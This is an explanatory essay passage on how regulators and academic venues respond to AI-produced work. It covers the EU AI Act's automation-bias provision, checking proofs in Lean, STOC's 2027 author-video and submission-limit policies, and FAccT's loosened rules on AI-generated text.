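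Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The European Commission proposed this requirement in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it covers systems that output only a number as well as those that write prose, so it wasn't a response to fluent chatbots. It isn't in force for high-risk systems yet. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of them, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

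Mathematicians have a stricter method, which is to write the theorem and every step of its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The prose plays no part in the check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of them came with such code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse). A referee can easily miss such an error in a well-written argument, but a proof assistant will reject any step that depends on it.

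A person still has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript's title. For example, Lean would accept a proof of almost any claim about whole numbers that are both even and odd, because no such numbers exist. But reading one statement closely is far less work than reading a hundred pages. Mathematicians used such tools well before AI wrote proofs. In 2003, Thomas Hales began a computer check of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, because human referees couldn't be completely certain it was right.

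The clearest example involving fluent writing comes from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared many more submissions, more mediocre work, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public with the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences each received about 800 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

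Only the third of these fears concerns misleading text, and the danger there is that readers will misjudge the human author. A competent paper used to be strong evidence that its author understood the subject. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* now ask for something like an interview, a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas and difficulties of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Production quality doesn't count, though reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof, so the paper must still be correct and complete without it, and reviewers may use language models to help check the mathematics. The committee evidently thinks that an explanation is still good evidence of understanding when a person gives it.

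FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has relaxed its rules over the same period. For 2026 it banned text generated by language models, except for disclosed help with grammar, formatting and fluency. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and take full responsibility for the work. They present the change as a move towards the authorship policy of the ACM, the computing society behind the conference.
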